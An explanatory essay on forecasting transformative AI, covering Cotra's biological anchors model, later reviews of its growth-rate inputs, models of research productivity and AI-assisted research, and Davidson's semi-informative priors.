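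## From a requirement and a growth rate to a date

A forecaster who has a requirement, a figure for the present supply and a yearly growth factor can calculate a date:

years = log10(requirement ÷ present supply) ÷ log10(yearly growth factor)

The first logarithm is the number of orders of magnitude still to go, and the second is the number gained each year. If the requirement is in 2020 FLOP, meaning computation used with 2020 algorithms, the supply has to be measured in effective compute with the same 2020 baseline.

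Suppose the gap is twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the distance from GPT-3 to the middle of Cotra's range. The table, which is an illustration and not a forecast, compares two growth rates and shows how the date changes if the requirement is a hundred times larger.

| Yearly growth | Orders of magnitude a year | Time to cross 12 | Time to cross 14 | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6× | 0.56 | 21.6 years | 25.2 years | 3.6 years |
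| 10.7× | 1.03 | 11.7 years | 13.6 years | 1.9 years |

Getting the requirement wrong by a factor of a hundred shifts the estimated date by two to four years, while getting the growth rate wrong shifts it by ten. At the slower growth rate, the requirement would have to be about 300,000 times smaller to bring the date forward by ten years.

The growth rate therefore matters more than the choice of anchor when estimates of the requirement differ by only a few orders of magnitude. But the medians of Cotra's anchors differ by up to thirteen orders of magnitude, a gap that would take 23 years to cover at the slower growth rate and nearly 13 at the faster one.

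The formula also assumes that growth stays constant. If the supply grows 10.7-fold a year for five years and 3.6-fold a year after that, the first five years cover 5.1 orders of magnitude and the remaining 6.9 take another twelve years, or about 17 years in total. AI that helps with research would instead make the date earlier. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the median date moved from 2053 to 2043 when Davidson added this feedback to Cotra's framework.

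### How Cotra got her dates

Cotra let growth slow down over time, and made three assumptions about it:

- A dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020. This would double every two and a half years and level off after a millionfold improvement. Recent doublings had taken three or four years, but she expected new chips to bring back the older, faster trend.
- Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors.
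- Spending on the largest training run would rise from about $1 million for AlphaStar to $1 billion in 2025. It would then double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest economy. At its height, the Manhattan Project took about half a per cent of American GDP.

Multiplying central values gives a rough version of her projection. The version below assumes a GDP of $20 trillion in 2020, growing 3 per cent a year, and leaves out her limits on algorithmic progress.

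| Year | Spending on one run | FLOP per dollar | Gain from algorithms | Effective compute, 2020 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1 million | 10^17 | 1× | 10^23 |
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4× | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | 1.6 × 10^18 | 16× | 1.4 × 10^29 |
| 2040 | $180 billion | 2.6 × 10^19 | 256× | 1.2 × 10^33 |
| 2050 | $490 billion | 4.1 × 10^20 | 4,100× | 8 × 10^35 |

Effective compute grows almost sevenfold a year until 2025, then about 2.5-fold a year until about 2042. Spending reaches its ceiling then, and growth slows to about 1.8-fold a year.

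To get a probability for a given year, Cotra calculated how likely each anchor's requirement was to be no larger than that year's supply, multiplied each result by the anchor's weight, and added them up. If every anchor's requirement were exactly its median, the sketch would give 25 per cent in 2040, because the supply would have passed the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which have weights of 5 and 20 per cent. By 2045 it would also have passed the genome and medium-horizon anchors, and the total would jump to 65 per cent. In the real model each anchor is a distribution over many orders of magnitude, so the probability rises smoothly. It can never exceed 90 per cent, the combined weight of the anchors.

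Her results were a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. The sketch gives only 5 per cent by 2031; her figure is higher because her wide distributions include requirements far below the medians. The sketch passes 50 per cent by 2045, and her median is later partly because of the limits on algorithmic progress. Epoch AI notes that she rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model overstated the chance of an early date, since regulation or some other obstacle could intervene, and understated the chance of a later one, since by then researchers would probably have found routes other than scaling up the methods of 2020. Each date is the year in which a developer could first afford the training run, and building the computers and doing the training would take longer.

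Summaries of her forecast differ by a few years. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares Karnofsky's reading of the report, about a 50 per cent chance by 2055, with its own, a 50 per cent chance by 2050. These differences are well within the uncertainty of the inputs.

### A reassuring test

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, used Cotra's published spreadsheet in *Biological Anchors* (2022) to test how much the inputs matter. He dropped the genome anchor and gave the other five 20 per cent each. He cut the ceiling on spending to 0.1 per cent of GDP and economic growth to 2 per cent, and assumed that computing prices would halve only every three and a half years. For algorithms he used Hernandez and Brown's faster rate, at which the computation needed halves about every year and a half. These changes moved the median date only from 2052 to 2065.

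That makes the forecast look more robust than it was. Faster algorithmic progress brings the date forward, while lower spending and more expensive chips push it back, so the changes partly cancelled out. His fast setting for algorithmic progress was only about 1.6-fold a year. The later estimate for language models is threefold a year, which halves the computation needed every seven and a half months and is far outside the range he tried.

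### The revision of 2022

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, reports that in 2020 she put the overall probability at about 15 per cent by 2036, with a median of about 2050. By 2022 she had raised the 2036 probability to 35 per cent and moved the median to about 2040. She also gave 15 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2050.

Cotra moved her forecast earlier because she had lowered the bar for what would count as transformative, thought it more plausible that training on short tasks would be enough, and had seen AI improve surprisingly fast. Possible regulation and the huge investments required were reasons for a later date. She attributed most of the change to further thought and conversations rather than to events in the world.

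Stein-Perlman (2022) announced the change on a forum the next day, in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. A reader asked him to add the 15 per cent chance by 2030 to the title, so that nobody would think they were safe until 2040. The request was sensible because a median of 2040 puts half the probability before that year.

### Assumed and observed growth

By February 2026, when Alexander reviewed the forecast again, there were five years of data to compare with Cotra's inputs. He relied on Crox's update of Davidson's model, which in turn used Epoch AI's measurements. He considers a median in the 2050s no longer plausible, and blames mainly one input:

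| Yearly growth | Cotra and Davidson assumed | Epoch AI observed |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Physical computation | 2.8× (implied) | 3.6× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |
| Effective compute, in Crox's own comparison | 2.5× | 12× |

Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to improve by about 30 per cent a year, but the observed rate was about 200 per cent. Measured in orders of magnitude, that difference accounts for roughly three quarters of the shortfall in the third row.

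It is only partly clear why Crox's figures differ from Alexander's. The 2.5 comes from the original settings of Davidson's interactive model, in which spending on computation for training grows about 1.9-fold a year, software improves about 1.2-fold, and slow gains in hardware make up the rest. Cotra's inputs also give about 2.5-fold a year, but only after 2025. With the very fast growth she expected before then, the average from 2020 to the mid-2030s is about 3.6-fold, which may be where Alexander's figure comes from. Alexander may instead have made a slip, because he gives the same number for Epoch's growth in physical computation.

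The gap between 10.7 and 12 is easier to explain. Crox noticed that Epoch's growth rates for spending and hardware, about 2.6-fold and 1.35-fold a year, multiply to only 3.5-fold, whereas Epoch's direct measurement of training compute gave 4.6-fold. Multiplied by threefold algorithmic progress, the first figure gives between 10 and 11, and the second gives 12 or more. The choice hardly affects the date, because twelve orders of magnitude take 11.7 years at 10.7-fold a year and 11.1 years at 12-fold.

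### Where the forecast was right

Alexander says Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation, and Grok 4, the largest training run with a public estimate, supports this. Her central assumptions for 2025 were $1 billion and 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, or 4 × 10^26 FLOP in total. Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and cost about $500 million. She overestimated spending by a factor of two and the price by a factor of two and a half, and the errors nearly cancelled.

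Her spending forecast may not stay accurate. She expected growth to slow after 2025 to a doubling every two years, about 1.4-fold a year, but so far the companies' computing budgets have kept growing much faster. Alexander also lists the length of training runs as a factor she ignored. This probably had little effect on her forecast, because it was in dollars per run and a longer run costs more.

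Other forecasters did considerably worse. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports predictions from the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on existential risks. Superforecasters, people with very good records in earlier contests, expected spending on the largest training runs to grow 6 to 11 per cent a year, and the expert participants expected 6 to 20 per cent. The cost of the largest runs has grown 3.5-fold, or 250 per cent, a year. The superforecasters expected algorithms to improve 1.2- to 1.6-fold a year and the experts expected 1.4- to 1.7-fold, so Cotra's low figure was typical at the time. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, whose author had worked with the institute, concluded that Cotra and the tournament's forecasters had all misjudged the price of computation in 2025, but that Cotra would prove closer.

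### The number she spent least time on

Cotra acknowledged in the report that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and that, of its four main components, she had thought about this one least. When she released the report with the post *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that many of its inputs were not well established.

Cotra began with Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months for image recognition. They had also found that, on fixed hardware, commercial programs had halved their running time on a standard set of optimisation problems every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. An older study by Katja Grace covered six fields. Cotra didn't examine it in detail, but Paul Christiano, who knew the results, thought they were consistent with a halving every 13 to 36 months.

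She chose two to three years, near the slow end of this range. She argued that researchers can make quick progress on a narrow task with a clear score because they can work on the score directly. Nobody had a transformative model to improve, so progress towards one would have to come indirectly, from better image classifiers or language models. It might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She expected many readers to disagree with this adjustment, and some to adjust in the other direction.

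Alexander attributes the error to matching AlexNet having become an easy task, when measured gains are larger on hard ones. By that reasoning, the rate of progress in the study she relied on was already too slow before she adjusted it. Even the fastest halving time in her evidence, 13 months, would have given a gain of 1.9-fold a year, well below threefold.

One reader of the review suspected that Cotra had chosen the date first, under pressure to give a respectable answer, and would have changed some other input to compensate if the rate for algorithms had been higher. Her 2022 revision had followed the general shift in opinion, and it had changed several parts of the model rather than simply raising this rate, so there was room to adjust. Alexander replied that Cotra had only one real study of the subject to go on, and that even rounding its result in the other direction would have given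 a date far too late. The evidence fits Alexander's account better, although, as the reader admitted, this kind of suspicion is very hard to disprove.

### How much one input can move the date

The sketch of Cotra's projection roughly illustrates the correction's effect. If algorithms improve threefold a year from 2020 and her other assumptions hold, effective compute reaches about 10^29 FLOP in 2025, sixty times her figure for that year. It then grows 5.6-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

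| Anchor, at its median | Year reached with her rate for algorithms | Year reached at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, short horizon | 2035 | 2028 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 2044 | 2032 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 2058 | 2037 |

The medium-horizon date moves by twelve years. Alexander claims that correcting this one input would have brought the forecast close to today's, and this sketch supports his claim. The dates from the three anchors also span nine years instead of 23, so disagreements about the requirement affect the forecast less.

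But most of that shift hasn't happened yet. A sixtyfold shortfall in 2025 is 1.8 orders of magnitude, or about four and a half years at Cotra's later rate of growth. The remaining seven or eight years depend on algorithms continuing to improve threefold a year until 2032. Over twelve years, that would be a more than 500,000-fold improvement, and Cotra had limited algorithmic progress because she doubted that such gains could continue indefinitely. A forecaster who adopts the observed rate has to decide what to do about those limits, and five years of data aren't enough to decide it.

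Alexander also attributes too much of Crox's 2030 date to the growth rates. Faster growth alone moves the date in Davidson's model only to late 2034, and Crox's much lower requirement accounts for the rest of the shift. The sketch gives a similar date for faster growth alone, reaching Davidson's requirement of 10^36 FLOP in 2034 at 5.6-fold growth a year.

### Two early critics

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's long report depended essentially on one assumption, that Moore's law would continue, because if computing keeps getting cheaper, people can eventually afford any amount of it, even as much as all the computation in evolution. Alexander never quite understood the objection. In his view, the report also assumes that no meteor will hit the Earth in the meantime, and a calculation can be useful even if it depends on background conditions.

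This reply is slightly too dismissive, because the rate at which computing gets cheaper is an input to the calculation and the absence of meteors isn't. But Nostalgebraist picked the wrong input. In the sketch, effective compute grows by about 13 orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2050. Spending contributes 5.7 of these, and cheaper computation and better algorithms contribute 3.6 each. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, cheaper computation actually contributed much less than either spending or five years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year.

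His broader complaint has held up much better. He thought that a model with many parts might depend on one or two numbers, and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong ones. He mentioned in passing that her forecast for algorithms relied on a single paper about image classifiers, and that forecast turned out to be the number that mattered most. Alexander makes a related point about the anchors, which took up most of the report and attracted most of the ridicule. He says the dates hardly change if one keeps only the medium-horizon anchor, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel. That depends on Cotra's weights being spread fairly evenly around the middle, and wouldn't reassure anyone confident of long horizons.

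About two years after Cotra's report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, first collected his disagreements with it and then adjusted its model to see how they changed the results. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he insisted that he hadn't chosen disagreements because they led to earlier dates. He concluded that the report gave too little weight to short timelines. He also correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data than she did.

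He also found the reason why her range was too narrow. Cotra used wide distributions for the requirement, but single fixed values for how fast prices fell and algorithms improved. A small change to the sketch shows how much this matters. With her rate for algorithms, and every anchor fixed at its median, the supply has passed only the lifetime anchor by 2033, which gives a probability of 5 per cent. At threefold a year, it has passed four anchors with a combined weight of 65 per cent. Suppose she had thought there was a one in four chance of the faster rate:

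0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 65% = 20%

Her probability for 2033 would have been four times as high without any change to her best guess. Alexander thinks that distributions for these inputs would also have allowed a formal test of which ones mattered, and that the test would have identified algorithms. This seems likely if the distribution for algorithmic progress was wide enough to include threefold a year, a rate the tournament's forecasters would have thought too fast.

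Hobbhahn soon revised his own numbers too. In December 2023 he added a note saying that his most aggressive prediction now seemed too late to him, and that his median was 2030 or sooner.

### Why the errors don't average out

People often defend estimates like Cotra's by comparing them with Fermi estimates, which multiply several rough guesses to get a reasonable answer. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a reply to the review, gives the example of estimating the number of car dealerships in the United States. Suppose 300 million people each buy a car every five years, each sale takes two hours, and a dealership has ten salespeople who each spend 2,000 hours a year selling. That makes 6,000 dealerships. If people actually buy a car every ten years, the answer is 3,000, but an error in another guess may well cancel this one.

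Errors in a growth rate compound because the forecaster raises the rate to a power. Over twenty years, threefold annual growth gives a total almost twenty million times larger than 1.3-fold annual growth. A mistake of the same size in the number of synapses in the brain would change the requirement by a factor of about two, or by a few times that after the forecaster applies the training formula. No plausible mistake in the synapse count would cancel the mistake about the rate of algorithmic progress.

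One early reader of Cotra's draft defended the framework by comparing it to a climate model. He argued that people who disagreed should enter their own numbers instead of averaging its dates with those from some other method. Hobbhahn and Crox did much the same with Cotra's and Davidson's models, and both got much earlier dates. The approach's strength is that critics could locate the error exactly, but this didn't help anyone who relied on the original date in the meantime.

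### The part nobody can check yet

Alexander compares Cotra's forecast with current expectations, which could also be wrong. As of October 2026, no event has contradicted her median of 2052, and she gave transformative AI only about an 8 per cent chance of arriving before 2030. The review can show that her inputs grew faster than she assumed, but not that the corrected date is right, because that also depends on the requirement, which nobody will know until someone builds the system.

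Even the comparison of 1.3 with 3 is indirect. Cotra was forecasting how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation needed for a transformative model, while Epoch measured how fast they reduced the computation needed for predicting text. Her argument that progress would be slower for a transformative model remains untested.

The low end of Cotra's range can already be partly checked. If algorithms improved threefold a year for five years, Grok 4's training comes to about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms. That is twelve times the median of the lifetime anchor, and Grok 4 didn't transform the economy. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year from there, the largest training run will pass the median of the short-horizon anchor in 2027, the genome anchor in late 2029 and the medium-horizon anchor in late 2030. If transformative AI still hasn't arrived by then, someone who started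 with Cotra's weights and treated each median as exact would have ruled out anchors holding 65 per cent of the weight. They would then have to put 43 per cent on long horizons, 29 per cent on evolution and 29 per cent on a requirement above all the anchors. Or they could conclude that the threefold gains had never counted towards a transformative model, in which case much less effective compute was available than it seemed and the anchors they had ruled out could still be right.

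## How much knowledge a research budget buys

In the projections so far, algorithms improve at a set yearly rate. But researchers produce those improvements, so the rate should change if their number stops growing or if AI systems begin to do research. Some forecasters have therefore tried to model how discoveries depend on research effort.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

An early attempt came from Ray Solomonoff, a mathematician who took part in the Dartmouth meeting of 1956. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, listed the milestones he expected and guessed how long each would take:

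| Milestone | Time after the one before |
|---|---|
| A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years from 1985, most likely 2 to 25 |
| A machine that can work usefully on improving itself, and one that can read almost any English text | 5 or 10 years |
| A machine about as good as a person at solving problems in fields such as mathematics and science | A few years |
| Machines with the combined capacity of all computer scientists | About 10 years |
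| Machines with many times that capacity | About 11 years |

The last figure comes from two equations. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power a dollar buys, also starting at 1. Let R be the yearly spending on machine researchers, scaled so that R = 1 would pay for a machine community the size of the human one at the starting price.

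dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

In the first equation, money adds machines to the community. In the second, a larger community makes the price of computing fall faster. Solomonoff set A at 0.173, so that a community of constant size halves the price every four years and one twice as large halves it every two. As computing gets cheaper, money buys more machine researchers, and the price falls faster still. Once the machines greatly outnumber the people, each doubling of the community takes half as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, just as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... never exceeds 2. Solomonoff called the end of that time the "infinity point".

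Solomonoff guessed that hardware as powerful as a brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. If the cost halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would initially buy a tenth of those machines each year (R = 0.1), and the infinity point would come about 11 years later, in 2036, if hardware were the only obstacle. Spending ten times as much would shorten the wait to 4.6 years, and spending a tenth as much would lengthen it to 21.5.

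Solomonoff knew that an infinity usually means the equations have stopped being valid. He claimed only that the community would very likely grow a hundredfold in those 11 years. But in his equations the community takes nearly ten years to grow tenfold and reaches a hundredfold only about six weeks before the infinity point, so the forecast depends on the equations staying valid almost until then. He admitted that "we only have a faith based on performance of the past" for the technologies that would keep prices falling.

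Solomonoff's hardware forecast was fairly good. It implies that a brain's worth of computing would cost about $23,000 in 2020. At the price Carlsmith quoted that year, the amount of computing in Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain would have cost about $100,000. Solomonoff had added in an afterthought that his own starting figure might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10.

The equations cover only the period after machines have become as good as human scientists. Solomonoff thought the general theory of problem solving was the most critical bottleneck, but he had no equation for it. He said few people were working on it, partly because the commercial success of expert systems was drawing graduate students away.

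### The research production function

Forecasters now mostly use a formula that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth. Applied to AI, it is

growth rate of efficiency = θ × (research input)^λ × (efficiency)^(−β)

Efficiency is how much a given amount of computation can achieve, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. Solomonoff's second equation has the same form, but it describes cheaper computing instead of better algorithms and sets λ = 1 and β = 0. So he assumed that doubling the number of researchers always doubles progress, and that progress never gets harder.

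The exponent λ measures how much faster research goes when more people work at once. If λ is 0.5, ten times the effort gives 10^0.5, or about 3.2 times the pace, and going ten times as fast takes a hundred times the effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes a λ below 1 to people working in parallel partly repeating each other's work. With λ at 0.5 and β at zero, Turing's sixty programmers would make about seven times as much progress in fifty years as 3,000 programmers would in one, for the same number of person-years.

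The software engineer Fred Brooks described a more extreme case in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, and observed that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, because experienced staff have to stop and train the newcomers and there are more people to keep informed. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk to each other, and a hundred people form 4,950. In the formula, extra effort always helps if λ is above zero, so Brooks's late project would need a negative λ, at least for a while.

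This might affect machine researchers less. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, expect them to coordinate better than people because they can share databases and run as identical copies. Solomonoff went further in his afterthoughts. He believed that a machine n times as large would do much more than n times as much science because its parts could share their thoughts in full detail. That would make λ greater than 1. Nobody has measured λ for a large group of machine researchers.

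The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as the easy ideas run out. With constant effort, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^β times as long as the one before. The best-known evidence comes from computer chips. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If there were about twenty doublings in between, each needed roughly 16 per cent more researchers than the last. They found research effort rising and research productivity falling everywhere they looked.

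This doesn't rule out an infinity point. If AI systems do all the research and their number grows in step with efficiency, the growth rate is proportional to efficiency raised to the power λ − β. Progress therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β, even though ideas keep getting harder to find. The ratio λ/β, which Eth and Davidson call r, is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. The figures for chips give an r of about 5, within the range of 5 to 7 that they report for computing hardware. For software they rely on estimates by Epoch AI:

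| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, by data needed | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability, a standard logic problem | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these. They reason that counting improvements made after the main training might up to double r, and that counting new abilities would perhaps double it again. Their best guess is 1 to 4. Both adjustments are judgements, and without them the range for image recognition runs from below 1 to above 1.

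Even the unadjusted estimates can be highly uncertain or unreliable, according to *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), which surveys the methods for obtaining them. In a table of older studies in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), estimates of one exponent range from 0.10 to 0.85, and estimates of the other range from 0.02 to 1.44.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

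The formula treats research input as one quantity, but AI research needs both researchers to come up with ideas and computers to test them. When Moravec argued that faster computers lead to the necessary methods, Hanson asked how the number of experiments depends on people and machines. The answer matters greatly if AI systems become researchers, because a laboratory could then add researchers much faster than computers.

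Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, clever researchers can largely make up for a shortage of computers, for example by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress. Suppose both inputs matter equally at first, and a laboratory gets a hundred times as many researchers but no more computers:

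| σ | Increase in effective research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0 | None |

With σ at 0.5, even a billion extra researchers could not do more than double the effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years. If the companies responded by buying much more computing per employee, the two inputs are probably easy to substitute for each other. They estimated σ at 2.58, well above 1.

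Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, because researchers may have to test their ideas on larger models as the largest models grow. In that case, a laboratory needs experiments near the size of its largest model, and the price of each one rose because models grew faster than computing got cheaper. Measuring computing by the number of such experiments it could run gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

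The two results imply opposite forecasts. If σ is above 1, AI researchers working on a fixed stock of computers can set off runaway progress when λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, they can do so only when β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu think a negative β is fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off runaway progress.

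Both estimates come from the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Other estimates put the ratio far higher. Denain and Wu's figures showed that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing that year went to work other than final training runs. An error that stays the same every year would not affect σ, because the method uses only changes over time. But if the ratio changed, both estimates could be wrong. The second is especially vulnerable, because a constant ratio implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Whitfill and Wu point this out and don't claim to know which estimate is right.

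Researchers may be able to work around a shortage of experiments. Eth and Davidson note that more efficient algorithms have also made experiments cheaper to run. This helps less if each new idea has to be tested on the largest current model, because companies tend to build larger models as training gets cheaper.

### Does AI already speed up its own development?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI's help with research is strong enough for progress to keep speeding up even if companies add no more people or computers. They published their answer in September 2026. It depends on three quantities:

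- The first is the return to research, which is r under another name. Algorithms have improved about threefold a year, and research effort has also grown about threefold a year, so they put r at 1.
- The second is how much efficiency it takes to make a better model. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on the combined scale of Ho and colleagues. One more point takes about 15 per cent more efficiency.
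- The third is how much more research a company gets done with a model that scores one point higher.

If r is 1, a 15 per cent increase in research effort eventually raises efficiency by 15 per cent, which is enough to gain the next point. Progress therefore sustains its own acceleration if each point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research output by at least 15 per cent to meet this condition.

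Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain from the sixteen points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

This is 9 per cent a point, below the threshold. Reaching it would have taken a roughly tenfold gain over the same sixteen points.

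The fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from a survey in the system card for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and relies on people's impressions of their own productivity. Technical workers in a wider METR survey in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent a point. Engineers' productivity also isn't the same as research output, because faster programmers still have to wait for experiments.

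The laboratories have published other measurements, which Cunningham and colleagues collect:

- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are easy to count, but a program with more of them isn't necessarily better, and much of research isn't programming.
- Anthropic compared its researchers with Claude on decisions about what to do next in AI research. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the models of 2025.
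- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, and the figure shows what OpenAI spent, not what it got in return.

All three point upwards. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising and don't rule out that it will soon cross the threshold.

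The 15 per cent threshold is uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, rather than threefold, and the figure for research effort stays the same, r rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent. That is below the 9 per cent estimate, so progress would already be sustaining its own acceleration. Two things count against this conclusion: the fourfold figure is probably exaggerated, and research effort has probably grown faster than threefold since AI began to contribute. On balance, the evidence favours the view that AI's help isn't yet strong enough to sustain the acceleration, but not by a wide margin.

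Even if the loop becomes strong enough, it may not stay that way. Suppose two parts of the training process each use half the computation, and AI cuts the computation for one of them by a factor of a hundred but can't improve the other. Total computation falls by slightly less than half, and then progress stalls. AI may also improve fastest at tasks that a computer can check, such as making a program run faster. That would speed up some AI research, but it wouldn't produce AGI unless the improvement also extended to most other work.

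### What steady progress leaves unmeasured

Forecasters have fitted these formulas to periods in which effort and efficiency both grew fairly smoothly. On such a path, history reveals only the ratio of the exponents:

growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort = λ/β

Threefold growth in both fits λ = β = 1 and λ = β = 0.2 equally well. But if effort suddenly increased tenfold, whether because a government paid for it or because AI systems took over the research, the pace would immediately become ten times as fast with λ = 1 and only 1.6 times as fast with λ = 0.2. Anyone planning a crash programme therefore needs to know λ itself, which can't be estimated from a record of smooth growth. Cunningham and colleagues accept that their method would stop working if AI research took off, which is when people would most want to use it. They propose that laboratories give randomly chosen teams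 more staff or computing and compare the results, or at least ask managers how much faster they would go with twice as much of either.

It is also hard to measure how much researchers contributed to past progress, because computing power was growing at the same time. Eth and Davidson warn that r might be much lower if computing power stopped growing, since some of the progress attributed to research may have come from having more machines for experiments.

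The formulas also measure progress on tasks that programs could already do, such as matching AlexNet. Finding the first method that achieves a result may take a different amount of effort, and a laboratory can spend years on it without increasing measured efficiency. The AI Futures model includes a research production function but also needs a separate assumption about how good an AI must be to replace a company's programmers.

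### Trials with an unknown chance of success

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimates when AGI might arrive without measuring progress toward it. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who learns each year only how much effort has gone into the field and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson asks what probability this person should assign, in 2021, to AGI arriving by a given year. He defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

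Each year of research counts as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. For such cases, Laplace's rule gives the next trial a chance of 1/(n + 2) after n failures and no successes. After the 64 failed years from 1956 to 2020, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20 per cent chance by the end of 2036. But in 1956, before any failures, it would have given a 91 per cent chance of AGI within ten years. Davidson thought this absurd, because ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly.

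He therefore let the forecaster choose the chance on the first trial. If that is 1/N, then after n failures the chance on the next trial is

1 ÷ (N + n/v)

The number v sets how stubborn the initial belief is. Davidson usually takes v = 1, which makes the first N − 1 trials together as likely to succeed as to fail. His central choice for N is 300. After 64 failures the yearly chance is 1 in 364, and the chance of at least one success in the next sixteen years is

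1 − (363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379) = 1 − 363/379 ≈ 4.2 per cent

With N at 300, the 64 failures lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is only weak evidence that it won't be built soon. Someone who puts the probability of AGI by 2036 well below 5 per cent must have expected from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

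He based N on comparisons with other kinds of discovery. He listed eleven great achievements of science and engineering, which had taken a median of 75 years. Each conjecture in a collection of notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. He thought all these comparisons were fairly weak, and considered anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 reasonable.

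Years are a crude measure of effort, so Davidson also defined a trial in two other ways. The first was a 1 per cent increase in the total researcher-years ever put into AI. He justified this with Jones's formula and the assumption that each 1 per cent improvement in the technology has the same chance of producing AGI. Because AI research was growing faster than most fields, more trials would take place each year, and the probability of AGI by 2036 rose to 8 per cent. The second was a 1 per cent increase in the computation used for the largest training run, which gave 15 per cent. After combining all these and leaving some probability that AGI is impossible, he arrived at about 8 per cent by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 per cent, and about 20 per cent by 2100.

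A reader of the summary *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the approach useless because AI research has no clear "first trial" and so no sensible probability to assign to it. Davidson can answer part of this objection. If a forecaster starts with a probability for a longer period, such as a 10 per cent chance in the first twenty years, it makes almost no difference whether a trial lasts a month or a year. He also argues that the trials needn't be real, since they are only a convenient way to spread probability over different amounts of effort.

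It does matter whether the forecaster counts time, people or computers, as the rise from 4 to 15 per cent shows. The start date matters less than one might expect, unless the forecaster began as an optimist:

| Chance on the first trial | Start in 2000 | Start in 1956 | Start in 1650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

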